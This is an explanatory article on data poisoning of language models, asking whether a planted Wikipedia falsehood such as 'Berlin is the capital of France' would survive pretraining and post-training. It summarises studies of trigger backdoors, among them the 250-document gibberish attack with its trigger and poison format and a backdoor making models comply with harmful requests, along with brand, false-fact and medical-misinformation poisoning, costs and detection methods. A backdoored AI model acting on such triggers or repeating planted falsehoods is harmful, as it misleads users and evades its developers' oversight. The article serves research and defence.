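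Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. In the middle of pretraining, each tenfold increase in the number of later steps erased about 25% of the original gain for exact copies and 21% for paraphrases, measured on sentences taken word for word from the passages. Chang and colleagues extended these trends and estimated that the 7-billion-parameter model would lose the whole gain after somewhere between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion further tokens. They followed it for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so this is a long extrapolation, and it applies to passages that the model had seen ten times. If the estimate holds, a passage at a random point in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would have at most about a one in five chance of still having any effect at the end.

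No other text contradicted the claims about the government of Mars. The model should forget a false capital of France faster, because it keeps training on correct statements, and each one lowers the probability of "Berlin" again. The village's founding date is subject only to the general forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured.

Later text counts for more because models forget some of what they learned earlier. A false statement near the end of training has less time to fade, and developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end, which slows forgetting further. OLMo 2's developers placed Wikipedia in midtraining, where a planted sentence would have this advantage. The false statements in Tian and Rizoiu's capital experiment also had it, because the models trained on them only after pretraining. Training order also leaves a lasting trace inside a model.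 *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and could tell from the model's internal activity how recently it had trained on each. The signal remained after thirty more passes over a mixture of the data.

### Facts too rare to learn

Forgetting undermines the formula most for the village, because a model may learn nothing from a single mention.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies. It first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then stalled before it learned who was born where. The stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about, and so fewer mentions of each. A model still at the first stage would give a village a founding date typical of villages, whatever the village's article says.

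A model's limited capacity is another obstacle. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text. When the biographies made up 30% of the training text or less, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of them. At 40% it recalled about 80%. More training hardly helped, and a smaller model still failed after training on each biography about 3,000 times. They argue that a model with limited capacity gets the lowest loss by storing whatever most improves its predictions, and rare facts improve them less than common patterns in the web text do.

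They derive a minimum frequency that a fact needs:

minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1),

where M is the model's capacity and α measures how fast its loss on web text falls as it grows. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Larger models are therefore open to false claims about more obscure subjects.

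Very small models can fail to learn even famous facts. *LensLapse* (2026) tracked how models completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" during training. Models with 14 and 70 million parameters never ranked "Paris" first. A model with 160 million parameters ranked it first after 32,000 steps, but by the end of training "Paris" had dropped to third, with a probability of 2.2%.

Other results suggest a smoother rise. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports that accuracy on invented facts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount. The results may differ partly because this test used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than recall, and partly because the models of Gu and colleagues had to store facts about hundreds of thousands of invented people.

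*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a model would learn new information about a subject in continued pretraining was how often that subject had appeared in earlier training. Models learned updates about well-known subjects briefly and then lost them, and they learned little about rare subjects. The village is easier to target than France in one way, because nothing contradicts the false date, but harder in another, because the model may not learn any date for it.

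### The "Outlandish" experiments

Experiments at Google DeepMind seem to show that a claim which contradicts everything else in the corpus does not fade quickly, although the results so far suggest that it should. For *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote Outlandish, a small dataset of five absurd claims, including one that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each claim had about 200 rewordings and two controls, a sensible passage and a jumble, that used the same unusual keywords.

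The team inserted these texts while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, and tested whether it could still predict the keywords later. It could do so for much longer with the absurd claims than with either control. Forgetting was quick at first and then levelled off. After the texts had been presented only ten times, the model could still predict some of the keywords 10,000 steps later, and the team reports memories that lasted tens of thousands of steps.

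Those steps were very small, because most of the experiments used batches of two examples, one of which was replaced by an inserted claim. Ten thousand such steps cover 20,000 examples, fewer than ten pretraining steps in the OLMo experiment, which had 2,048 sequences each. Chang and colleagues also found that with smaller batches a model learns more from each exposure but forgets it after far fewer tokens. The fine-tuning data also didn't repeatedly contradict the story about Uranus, as ordinary pretraining text would contradict a false capital. The experiments show that an absurd claim can last longer than a sensible one under the same conditions, but not that it would survive trillions of tokens.

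A follow-up studied how such claims spread. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, expanded the dataset to 1,320 texts and inserted them one at a time. After a model had learned a passage linking joy with the colour vermilion, it also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They call this priming, and they measure it as the average of

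probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

over unrelated prompts on the same theme.

The best predictor of priming was how unlikely the keyword was in its passage before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused clear priming, and those above that threshold caused very little. The pattern was already visible after three presentations, one every 20 batches. Any competent model presumably gives "Berlin" a probability far below that threshold as the capital of France, so a model that did learn the false capital might also name Berlin as the capital of other countries.

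Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the spread. Rewriting the passage so that it leads up to the surprising word in smaller steps cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters cut it by 96%. Both left the model's memory of the passage largely intact. Applied to the Berlin edit, they might keep the error from spreading to other countries, but the model would still learn that the capital of France is Berlin.

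## Three ways to measure the amount of poison

Papers on data poisoning measure the amount of false text in different units, and the same edit can look large in one unit and negligible in another. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training tokens. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or false statements, regardless of corpus size. The false-to-true ratio, f/t, is the number of false statements about a fact divided by the number of true ones.

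Suppose a model sees an altered passage of 100 tokens three times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The poisoning rate is

(3 × 100) / 10,000,000,000,000 = 3 in 100 billion,

and the poison count is 3. Neither number depends on the subject of the passage, but the ratio does. The table assumes that a million other statements name Paris as the capital of France, and that one other page gives the village's true founding date.

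| Measure | False capital of France | False founding date of a village |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 3 in 100 billion | 3 in 100 billion |
| Poison count | 3 | 3 |
| False-to-true ratio | 3 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Ideal probability of the false answer, f/(t + f) | 0.0003% | 75% |

The million is only an illustration, because true statements are hard to count. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) counted the texts that mention both a country and its capital, for 78 such pairs. The search returned zero for Italy–Rome and Bulgaria–Sofia, although each capital's name occurs millions of times, so the researchers had to repeat the counts with another setting. They also damaged models, for example by compressing them, and checked which capitals the models could still name. The frequency of the capital's name predicted this better (rank correlations of 0.56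 to 0.78) than the frequency of the phrase "capital of [country] is [capital]" (0.23 to 0.53). A count of one sentence pattern is therefore a poor estimate of t.

The poisoning rate is easy to calculate but depends on text unrelated to the fact. The *API Endpoint* documentation for infini-gram, a tool for searching training corpora, lists 383 billion tokens for the Pile and 4.6 trillion for a corpus made for OLMo 2. Three copies of a passage would therefore have a poisoning rate 12 times higher in the Pile than in the OLMo 2 corpus. If a developer doubles a corpus by adding computer code, the rate halves, even though the code adds no sentences about Paris.

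### Experiments at a fixed rate

Zhang and colleagues expressed the amount of poison as a rate. Their most effective attack was a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The poisoned documents were invented chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the reply was a string of random characters. After post-training, they gave the models ordinary instructions followed by the trigger, and counted a reply as gibberish if another language model assigned its tokens very low probability.

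Zhang and colleagues started with a poisoning rate of 0.1% and lowered it tenfold at a time to 0.0001%. They found that the backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, and that 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. All their models, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% meant a million poisoned tokens.

Because every model saw the same amount of text, these experiments can't show whether the rate or the count matters. An attacker poisoning Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens in the same way would need 59 million poisoned tokens if the rate matters, but still only a million if the count does.

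### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while models and training sets grew. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

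The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended with 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers tested the models by having them continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

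With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a share that varied widely between training sets.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
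| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model thus learned the backdoor at less than a twentieth of the smallest model's poisoning rate. Anthropic's charts suggest that larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 of them, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference to these numbers.

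Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. But when they put more poisoned examples in each training step, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to be adjusted a certain number of separate times to learn the behaviour. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's remark that an attacker guaranteed to get one web page into the training data could simply make that page longer, unless the developer splits the page and scatters the pieces through training.

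The pattern also held in fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the required k by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data, since lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the required number from 20 to 90. The number 250 therefore belongs to one attack under one set of training conditions, and the more general finding is that it hardly changed as the clean data grew.

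Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models above 13 billion parameters. In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex triggered behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The attack worked more often in larger models, and it still worked occasionally when the poison made up 0.0005% of the 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 tokens.

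### From 250 documents to the capital of France

Press reports soon connected the result with Wikipedia and with false information. In The Independent's *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*, two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, say that it would be "relatively easy" to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* concludes that disinformation campaigns such as the Russian "Pravda" network, which tries to get propaganda into training data, would be more dangerous than people had thought. Applied to the Berlin edit, the argument is:

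1. 250 poisoned documents are enough to poison a language model of any size.
2. An attacker can put 250 poisoned documents into Wikipedia.
3. Therefore 250 edits can make a model give Berlin as the capital of France.

Both premises are weaker than they look. "Any size" means up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 20 times as much text. Anthropic states that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Writing 250 false passages for Wikipedia is easy, but they also have to remain on the site until the next dump. At the average chance of 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated, 250 successes would take about 3,850 attempts. The edits would also contain much less text, since 250 copies of the seven-token sentence about Berlin total 1,750 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the documents in the experiment.

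But even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the trigger in the experiment appeared almost only in the poisoned documents. In the formula f/(t + f), t is then close to zero, so the ideal probability of gibberish after the trigger is close to 1 however much ordinary text the developer adds. A real model still needs some number of examples to learn the association, which is presumably why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded.

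For Paris, t is large. With a million true statements, 250 false ones bring the ideal probability of "Berlin" to 0.025%, and the attacker needs about a million to make "Berlin" as likely as "Paris". If a developer doubles the corpus by adding more text of the same kind, the number of true statements about Paris roughly doubles, and so does the number of false statements needed, while the required ratio of false to true statements stays the same.

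The required million false sentences, at seven tokens each, make up only 0.00007% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, less than half the rate at which the 13-billion-parameter model learned the gibberish backdoor. Comparing only rates would make the false capital look like the easier attack, even though it needs 4,000 times as many false statements as the backdoor needed documents.

The fine-tuning experiments also suggest that opposing examples matter much more than unrelated ones. In one, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every example of this, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The data they increased a hundredfold were harmless questions and answers, which didn't compete with the backdoor. In another test, they took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned from 90 or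 180 poisoned examples to switch to German, and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, although nearly 10,000 clean examples in the original dataset hadn't stopped the models from learning the backdoor. Order probably contributed too, because the opposing examples came last.

Teaching a model false facts directly also gives less dramatic results than the gibberish backdoor. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about 40 false facts. The "belief rate" was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. With 250 documents per fact, it would have been about 30%. The model trained on the false documents after its original pretraining, so it did not go on to train on trillions of other tokens that could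 have made it forget them.

### When the count matters without a trigger

A claim can have little competition even without a trigger. Graf and colleagues planted chats that favoured one brand over another, for example Citroen over Renault, in the pretraining data of models of different sizes. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. They reported the amount of poison as a rate, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same rate meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. Multiplying each rate by the size of the training set gives a count that can be compared across models. The shifts below are the differences they found between poisoned and clean models before post-training.

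| Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift towards the promoted brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

At the same poisoning rate of 0.001%, the shift was nearly four times as large in the bigger model. With similar numbers of poisoned tokens, the two models shifted by similar amounts, although one had trained on 20 times as much text. The three sizes in between roughly fit the same pattern. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect better than the rate here, even without a trigger. This is probably because ordinary web pages seldom discuss whether Citroen or Renault is better on rough roads.

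These shifts took much more than 250 short documents. The 11-point shift took 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 chats at roughly 50 tokens each. The measure is also lenient, since a model can slightly favour a brand in such a comparison and never mention it in an answer. The shifts were also in opinions, for which no large body of text consistently supports one right answer.

### Facts that almost nobody has written about

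The argument from 250 documents is most likely to hold for a fact such as the village's founding date. If no other page gives the date, t is zero, as it is for a rare trigger, and a larger corpus adds no competing statements. Many real subjects fall between the village and France. For example, 250 false statements about a small island territory would compete with far fewer true ones than the same number about France.

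The closest evidence for the village comes from an experiment in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) on how models memorise private information. *Hubble* trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. It added made-up biographies containing details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address, inserting each one between 1 and 256 times. Nothing in the corpus contradicted these details, so the results should apply to a false founding date as well as to a true one.

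With 16 copies of a biography in its 100 billion tokens of training data, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the biography up to that point. The inserted texts averaged about 98 tokens, so 16 copies total about 1,600 tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount in the 250 gibberish documents. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name, which is closer to how a user would ask about a village. Rewording the biographies instead of copying them helped the larger model answer from the name alone, at least when there were many versions.

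Even one exposure can have a measurable effect. The researchers also inserted questions and answers from PopQA, a quiz about people, places and works. The models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more of these questions correctly after a single insertion. The quiz answers are true, though, so other text in the corpus may have helped.

The biography results also contradict the idea that only the number of copies matters. Wei and colleagues found that models remembered the same number of copies less well after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, and they conclude that memory depends on frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution in their backdoor experiments. Forgetting probably explains part of the difference, because the copies of a biography are further apart in a longer training run and the model forgets more between them.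 In the main backdoor experiments, the models grew together with the corpus, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the extra forgetting. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of text for a model of fixed size also made little difference to the backdoor. But remembering one person's details is harder than producing random tokens after a trigger, and may suffer more from forgetting.

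Timing also had a large effect on memory for the biographies. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the biographies by the end. When they inserted all the copies in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

The *Hubble* results give a rough estimate of how many copies of a false date a model must see to learn it. If only the count matters, 16 copies would also be enough in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If only the rate matters, it would take 59 times as many, or about 940. A larger model might need fewer copies, and any model would need more if the user gave only the village's name. A single Wikipedia article that the developer uses four times is below both numbers, so the model would probably learn the false date only if other websites repeated it.

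## Whether false claims planted in pretraining survive later training

A model that learns a false founding date for a village during pretraining may lose it during post-training. Post-training changes the same parameters that store the date, so it can weaken the claim even if no example mentions the village. Few experiments test this directly, because pretraining a model is expensive and most researchers add false text by fine-tuning a finished model. Three studies did put false or slanted claims into pretraining text. Two followed the models through post-training, and the third, on medical misinformation, tested them straight after pretraining.

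### What counts as persistence

Suppose a test records how often a model prefers the planted answer. Post-training can change this score in a clean model too. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their clean models, the models' preference for the brands in the experiment moved by up to two percentage points, although nobody had poisoned them. A fair test therefore compares the poisoned model with a clean one that has had the same post-training:

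remaining shift = poisoned model's score − clean model's score, both after post-training.

Dividing this by the same difference before post-training gives the share of the effect that survived.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the remaining shift is measurable. By this definition, a claim can persist after losing nine tenths of its strength. A remaining shift near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have forgotten the planted behaviour or may never have learned it. One of their backdoors, meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but in the final version they say the models had never reliably learned it. Settling such a question requires a measurement before post-training, and for most of their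 attacks they had only a few sample outputs from that stage.

### A hundred planted comparisons

For their false-fact experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew up 50 false factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. Another 50 comparisons favoured one product or company over a competitor, chosen at random. For each comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. The researchers put 40 of each set into the pretraining text with the agreeing answer and kept ten for testing.

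The planted texts were short chats in the formats of five existing chatbots. The researchers used a different format in post-training, because a real attacker wouldn't know which format to copy. As in their other main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens. They post-trained the model first on example answers from two public collections of conversations, then with preference training on pairs of answers from the same collections.

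After both stages, the poisoned models still preferred the planted answers more often than the clean models did, for facts as well as products. The paper shows these shifts only as bars without printed values, on a scale marked up to 25 percentage points. The shifts are also averages, so a rise of ten points over 50 facts could mean that the model changed its preference completely on five facts, or on one test question in ten for every fact.

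The chatbot that called Texas slightly smaller than California gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. The real figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. It also wrongly claimed that Texas is more densely populated. The wrong areas may result from the planted comparison, but weak models often get such numbers wrong anyway. This model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for a model of the same design trained on the full corpus. The Texas reply is an illustration rather than a measurement, because there is no clean model's answer to the same question to compare it with. The paper's opening drawing, in which a chatbot calls Japan larger than Russia, is an invented example, not real model output.

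### How much text each claim took

Zhang and colleagues don't state how many tokens they spent on each claim, but their other figures allow an estimate. They list seven poisoning settings. The gibberish backdoor accounts for four of these, one for each poisoning rate, and the other three attacks for one each. All 100 comparisons therefore seem to have shared a single setting, with 0.1% of 100 billion tokens between them:

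100,000,000 poisoned tokens / 100 comparisons = 1,000,000 tokens per comparison.

At roughly 50 tokens per chat, there are 20,000 chats for each claim, and each of the 40 questions appears about 500 times. An attacker would need about 143,000 copies of "The capital of France is Berlin" to plant as many tokens.

Few pages state outright that an elephant is heavier than a hippopotamus, so 20,000 chats claiming the opposite probably far outnumbered the direct true statements. If the models simply favored the more frequent claim, they would nearly always prefer the false answer, so a shift of at most about 25 points looks small. Post-training may have removed much of a larger effect. Indirect evidence may also have helped the models retain the true answer, because articles about the two animals give their weights even if they never compare them.

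An attacker who altered only Wikipedia could reach about 0.009% of the corpus, not the 0.27% that Zhang and colleagues calculated. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is 9 million tokens, enough for nine claims at a million tokens each, compared with a hundred claims in the experiment. Even then, the attacker would have to replace the whole text of one in fifteen Wikipedia articles with invented chats just before a dump. Copies elsewhere on the web could add to the total, as the researchers note, but only if they were made before editors restored the text.

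### The effect before and after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues measured the same kind of preference before and after fine-tuning, so their results show how much of the effect was lost. For each of three brand comparisons, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, planted 40 and tested on the other 20. Each poisoned model received text about only one comparison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples from the data for Olmo 3, without preference training.

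They also varied the form of the poison. One version labeled the user's and the assistant's turns, while another was a plain question followed by its answer, without labels. The table gives the shifts in percentage points when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Model size (parameters) | Labelled chats, before | Labelled chats, after | Plain text, before | Plain text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
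| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 18.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept 40% of the shift from labelled chats, and the largest kept about 14%. The largest model kept none of the shift from plain text.

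Raising the poisoning rate didn't help the claim survive in the largest model. With labelled chats, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 3.3 points at 0.01% and 2.6 points at 0.1%. At the highest rate, the model had trained on about 52 million tokens promoting a single brand, or roughly a million short chats.

Shifts this small may be partly chance, since each score comes from only 60 test questions. Still, all 15 remaining shifts from labelled chats, across five model sizes and three rates, were positive. That would be unlikely if the poison had no lasting effect, although the results aren't independent, because poisoned models of the same size share a clean baseline.

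The loss may also look larger than it was because the test format changed. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before fine-tuning, but in the format used for fine-tuning afterwards. A model might still favour Citroen in the old format but not in the new one, in which case fine-tuning would have hidden the preference without erasing it. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show how much of the loss came from the change in format.

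The plain-text results are more relevant to Wikipedia, which contains no chats. Even these texts were questions with answers, so they resembled a user's request more closely than an encyclopedia sentence does. If a million plain repetitions leave no measurable preference in a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, a single altered sentence about a contested subject is very unlikely to leave one.

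### Why the two studies may disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that planted false claims still had a consistent effect after two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found that one stage removed most of the effect in much smaller models.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
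| Planted claims | 50 facts, 50 product preferences | 3 brand preferences |
| Poisoned tokens per claim, largest model | about 1 million | about 520,000 to 52 million |
| Form of the poison | chats in five formats | one format per model |
| Post-training | example answers, then preferences | example answers only |

The amount of poison can't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues used up to 50 times as much per claim. Preference training can't either, because it gave Zhang and colleagues' models more opportunity to forget. Model size is a doubtful explanation, since the effect survived less well in Graf and colleagues' larger models, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size.

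A more likely cause is the variety of formats. A model that sees the same claim in five kinds of chat is more likely to apply it in a sixth, much as varied wording helps a model learn a fact rather than memorize a sentence. Graf and colleagues gave each model only one format, so the models may have learned to apply the claim only in that format. The fine-tuning data differed as well, and neither team tested its models on the other's data. But the disagreement could be smaller than it appears. Both teams found mostly positive shifts after post-training, and Zhang and colleagues did not print their values, so readers can't tell how much larger their shifts were for the same brands.

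In both experiments, the post-training examples were general conversations, not lessons about Texas or Citroen, so any loss of the false claims came from unrelated training. Neither experiment tested what happens when a developer trains the model on the correct answer, which would directly counter the false one.

### A preferred sentence is not yet an answer

Both studies compare only two possible replies, but a chatbot can give many others. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of replying that Citroen is better, a 1% chance of replying that Renault is better, and a 97% chance of replying that the choice depends on the driver. The attack would count as a success under this test, though few users would read the planted claim.

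The measure can also miss an effect. If a model assigns 98% probability to Paris and 2% to Berlin, the test records no success because the true answer is more likely, but a chatbot built on that model could still tell one user in fifty that the capital is Berlin. An experimenter has to let a poisoned model answer freely and count its false answers to find out how often it states a falsehood. Zhang and colleagues print a few free answers, including the one about Texas, but don't report how often the model stated their false facts.

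### False medical articles

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added false medical articles to the Pile, an open corpus which includes three copies of Wikipedia. They then had clinicians judge the resulting models' output for harm.

The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the false articles, which read like research papers but contradicted accepted medical practice, for instance by playing down the risks of an operation. For each area of medicine, the team generated 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens, with 5,000 for each of ten terms. This cost less than $100.

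The main experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One model was trained on clean text, and for six others the false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text. At 0.5%, the training text contained about 157 million false tokens, and each article appeared roughly five times. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages the models had generated from prompts such as a treatment's name followed by "risks". The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted subjects and, TechSpot reports, about medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

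The researchers then tested much smaller amounts. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the answers at this rate contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect, because a clean model of this size also makes medical mistakes.

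Zhang and colleagues also seem to have used a million tokens for each comparison, but here the training data contained a much larger amount of accurate text on the subject. Most mentions of medical terms in the Pile come from PubMed, a library of biomedical research. The 2,000 false articles may have had an effect on a subject as widely covered as vaccines because the test was broad. Any harmful statement counted, and an opening such as "vaccine dangers" has no single correct continuation that the false text must outweigh. The result suggests that a small amount of poison can make bad advice somewhat more common, but it doesn't show that 2,000 articles could reverse one settled fact.

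The researchers estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and still cost under $100. This assumes that the poisoning rate must stay at 0.001%. If only the number of articles matters, 2,000 would be enough. If the ratio of false to true statements matters, the number needed depends on how much accurate medical text the larger corpus contains.

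The medical models had not been through post-training and wrote their passages as plain continuations of a prompt. The study therefore shows that models can learn from small amounts of false medical text, but not that the harm would persist in a post-trained chatbot. Graf and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the harm to shrink.

Alber and colleagues also sorted the parts of the Pile by how easily an outsider could add false text. They classed web pages from Common Crawl as "vulnerable" and Wikipedia as "stable", because Wikipedia's editors have a reputation for catching vandalism. But they warned that the editors may miss changes to less popular articles.

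### Why ordinary tests miss the damage

Common benchmarks did not reveal which medical models were poisoned, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. The benchmarks included medical licensing exam questions, questions about research abstracts, and general tests of language and common sense. The researchers also repeated the multiple-choice questions with the answers in different orders, since models tend to favour certain answer positions.

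There are two likely reasons for this. A benchmark with over a thousand exam questions has few about any one of the ten targeted terms, so wrong answers on those hardly change the total. And models with 1.3 billion parameters probably do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall. A larger model might show more damage on targeted questions, but a general score would still be almost useless for detecting a single false fact. A test of world capitals that included France could catch the Berlin claim, but no standard test covers the founding date of a particular village.

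### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes instead of looking for damage inside the model. Their three-step method compares the text with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, treats, headache".

1. GPT-4 extracts medical claims from the text and writes each one as a triplet.
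2. A smaller language model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest concepts in the graph, so that different names for the same disease can match.
3. The program checks whether the graph contains the claimed relation. It flags claims for which it finds no match as possibly harmful.

Negative statements need separate handling. The graph seldom records that a claim is false, so a program that looks only for similar wording could match "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" with an entry for a drug that does treat it.

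The method caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%, according to Alber and colleagues. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught, R, with the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for P gives about 80%, so roughly one flagged passage in five was harmless. This may be acceptable if a doctor reviews the warnings, but it would annoy users of a chatbot that withheld every flagged answer.

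The method depends heavily on the quality of the graph. The chosen graph had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, which a program compiled from PubMed. With another well-known medical database, the method recognised only about 11% of true, harmless relations, because that database mainly links synonyms. It has no path, for example, from appendicitis to the operation that removes the appendix.

For the capital of France, a similar check would be simple, since any general knowledge graph includes Paris. The village's founding date is harder to check. If the graph doesn't include it, the program will flag the true date as readily as the false one. If someone filled the graph from Wikipedia after the edit, the program will confirm the false date. The check works best for well-documented facts, which a model is also least likely to get wrong.

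### Can detection tools find a false fact?

Most tools for detecting poisoned models look for backdoors. *BackFlush* (2026), which describes one such tool, notes that most earlier methods assume explicit triggers and don't carry over to misinformation. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) raises the same problem with trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspicious behaviour to the phrase that sets it off. If a model has learned the wrong capital for France, there is no such phrase to find.

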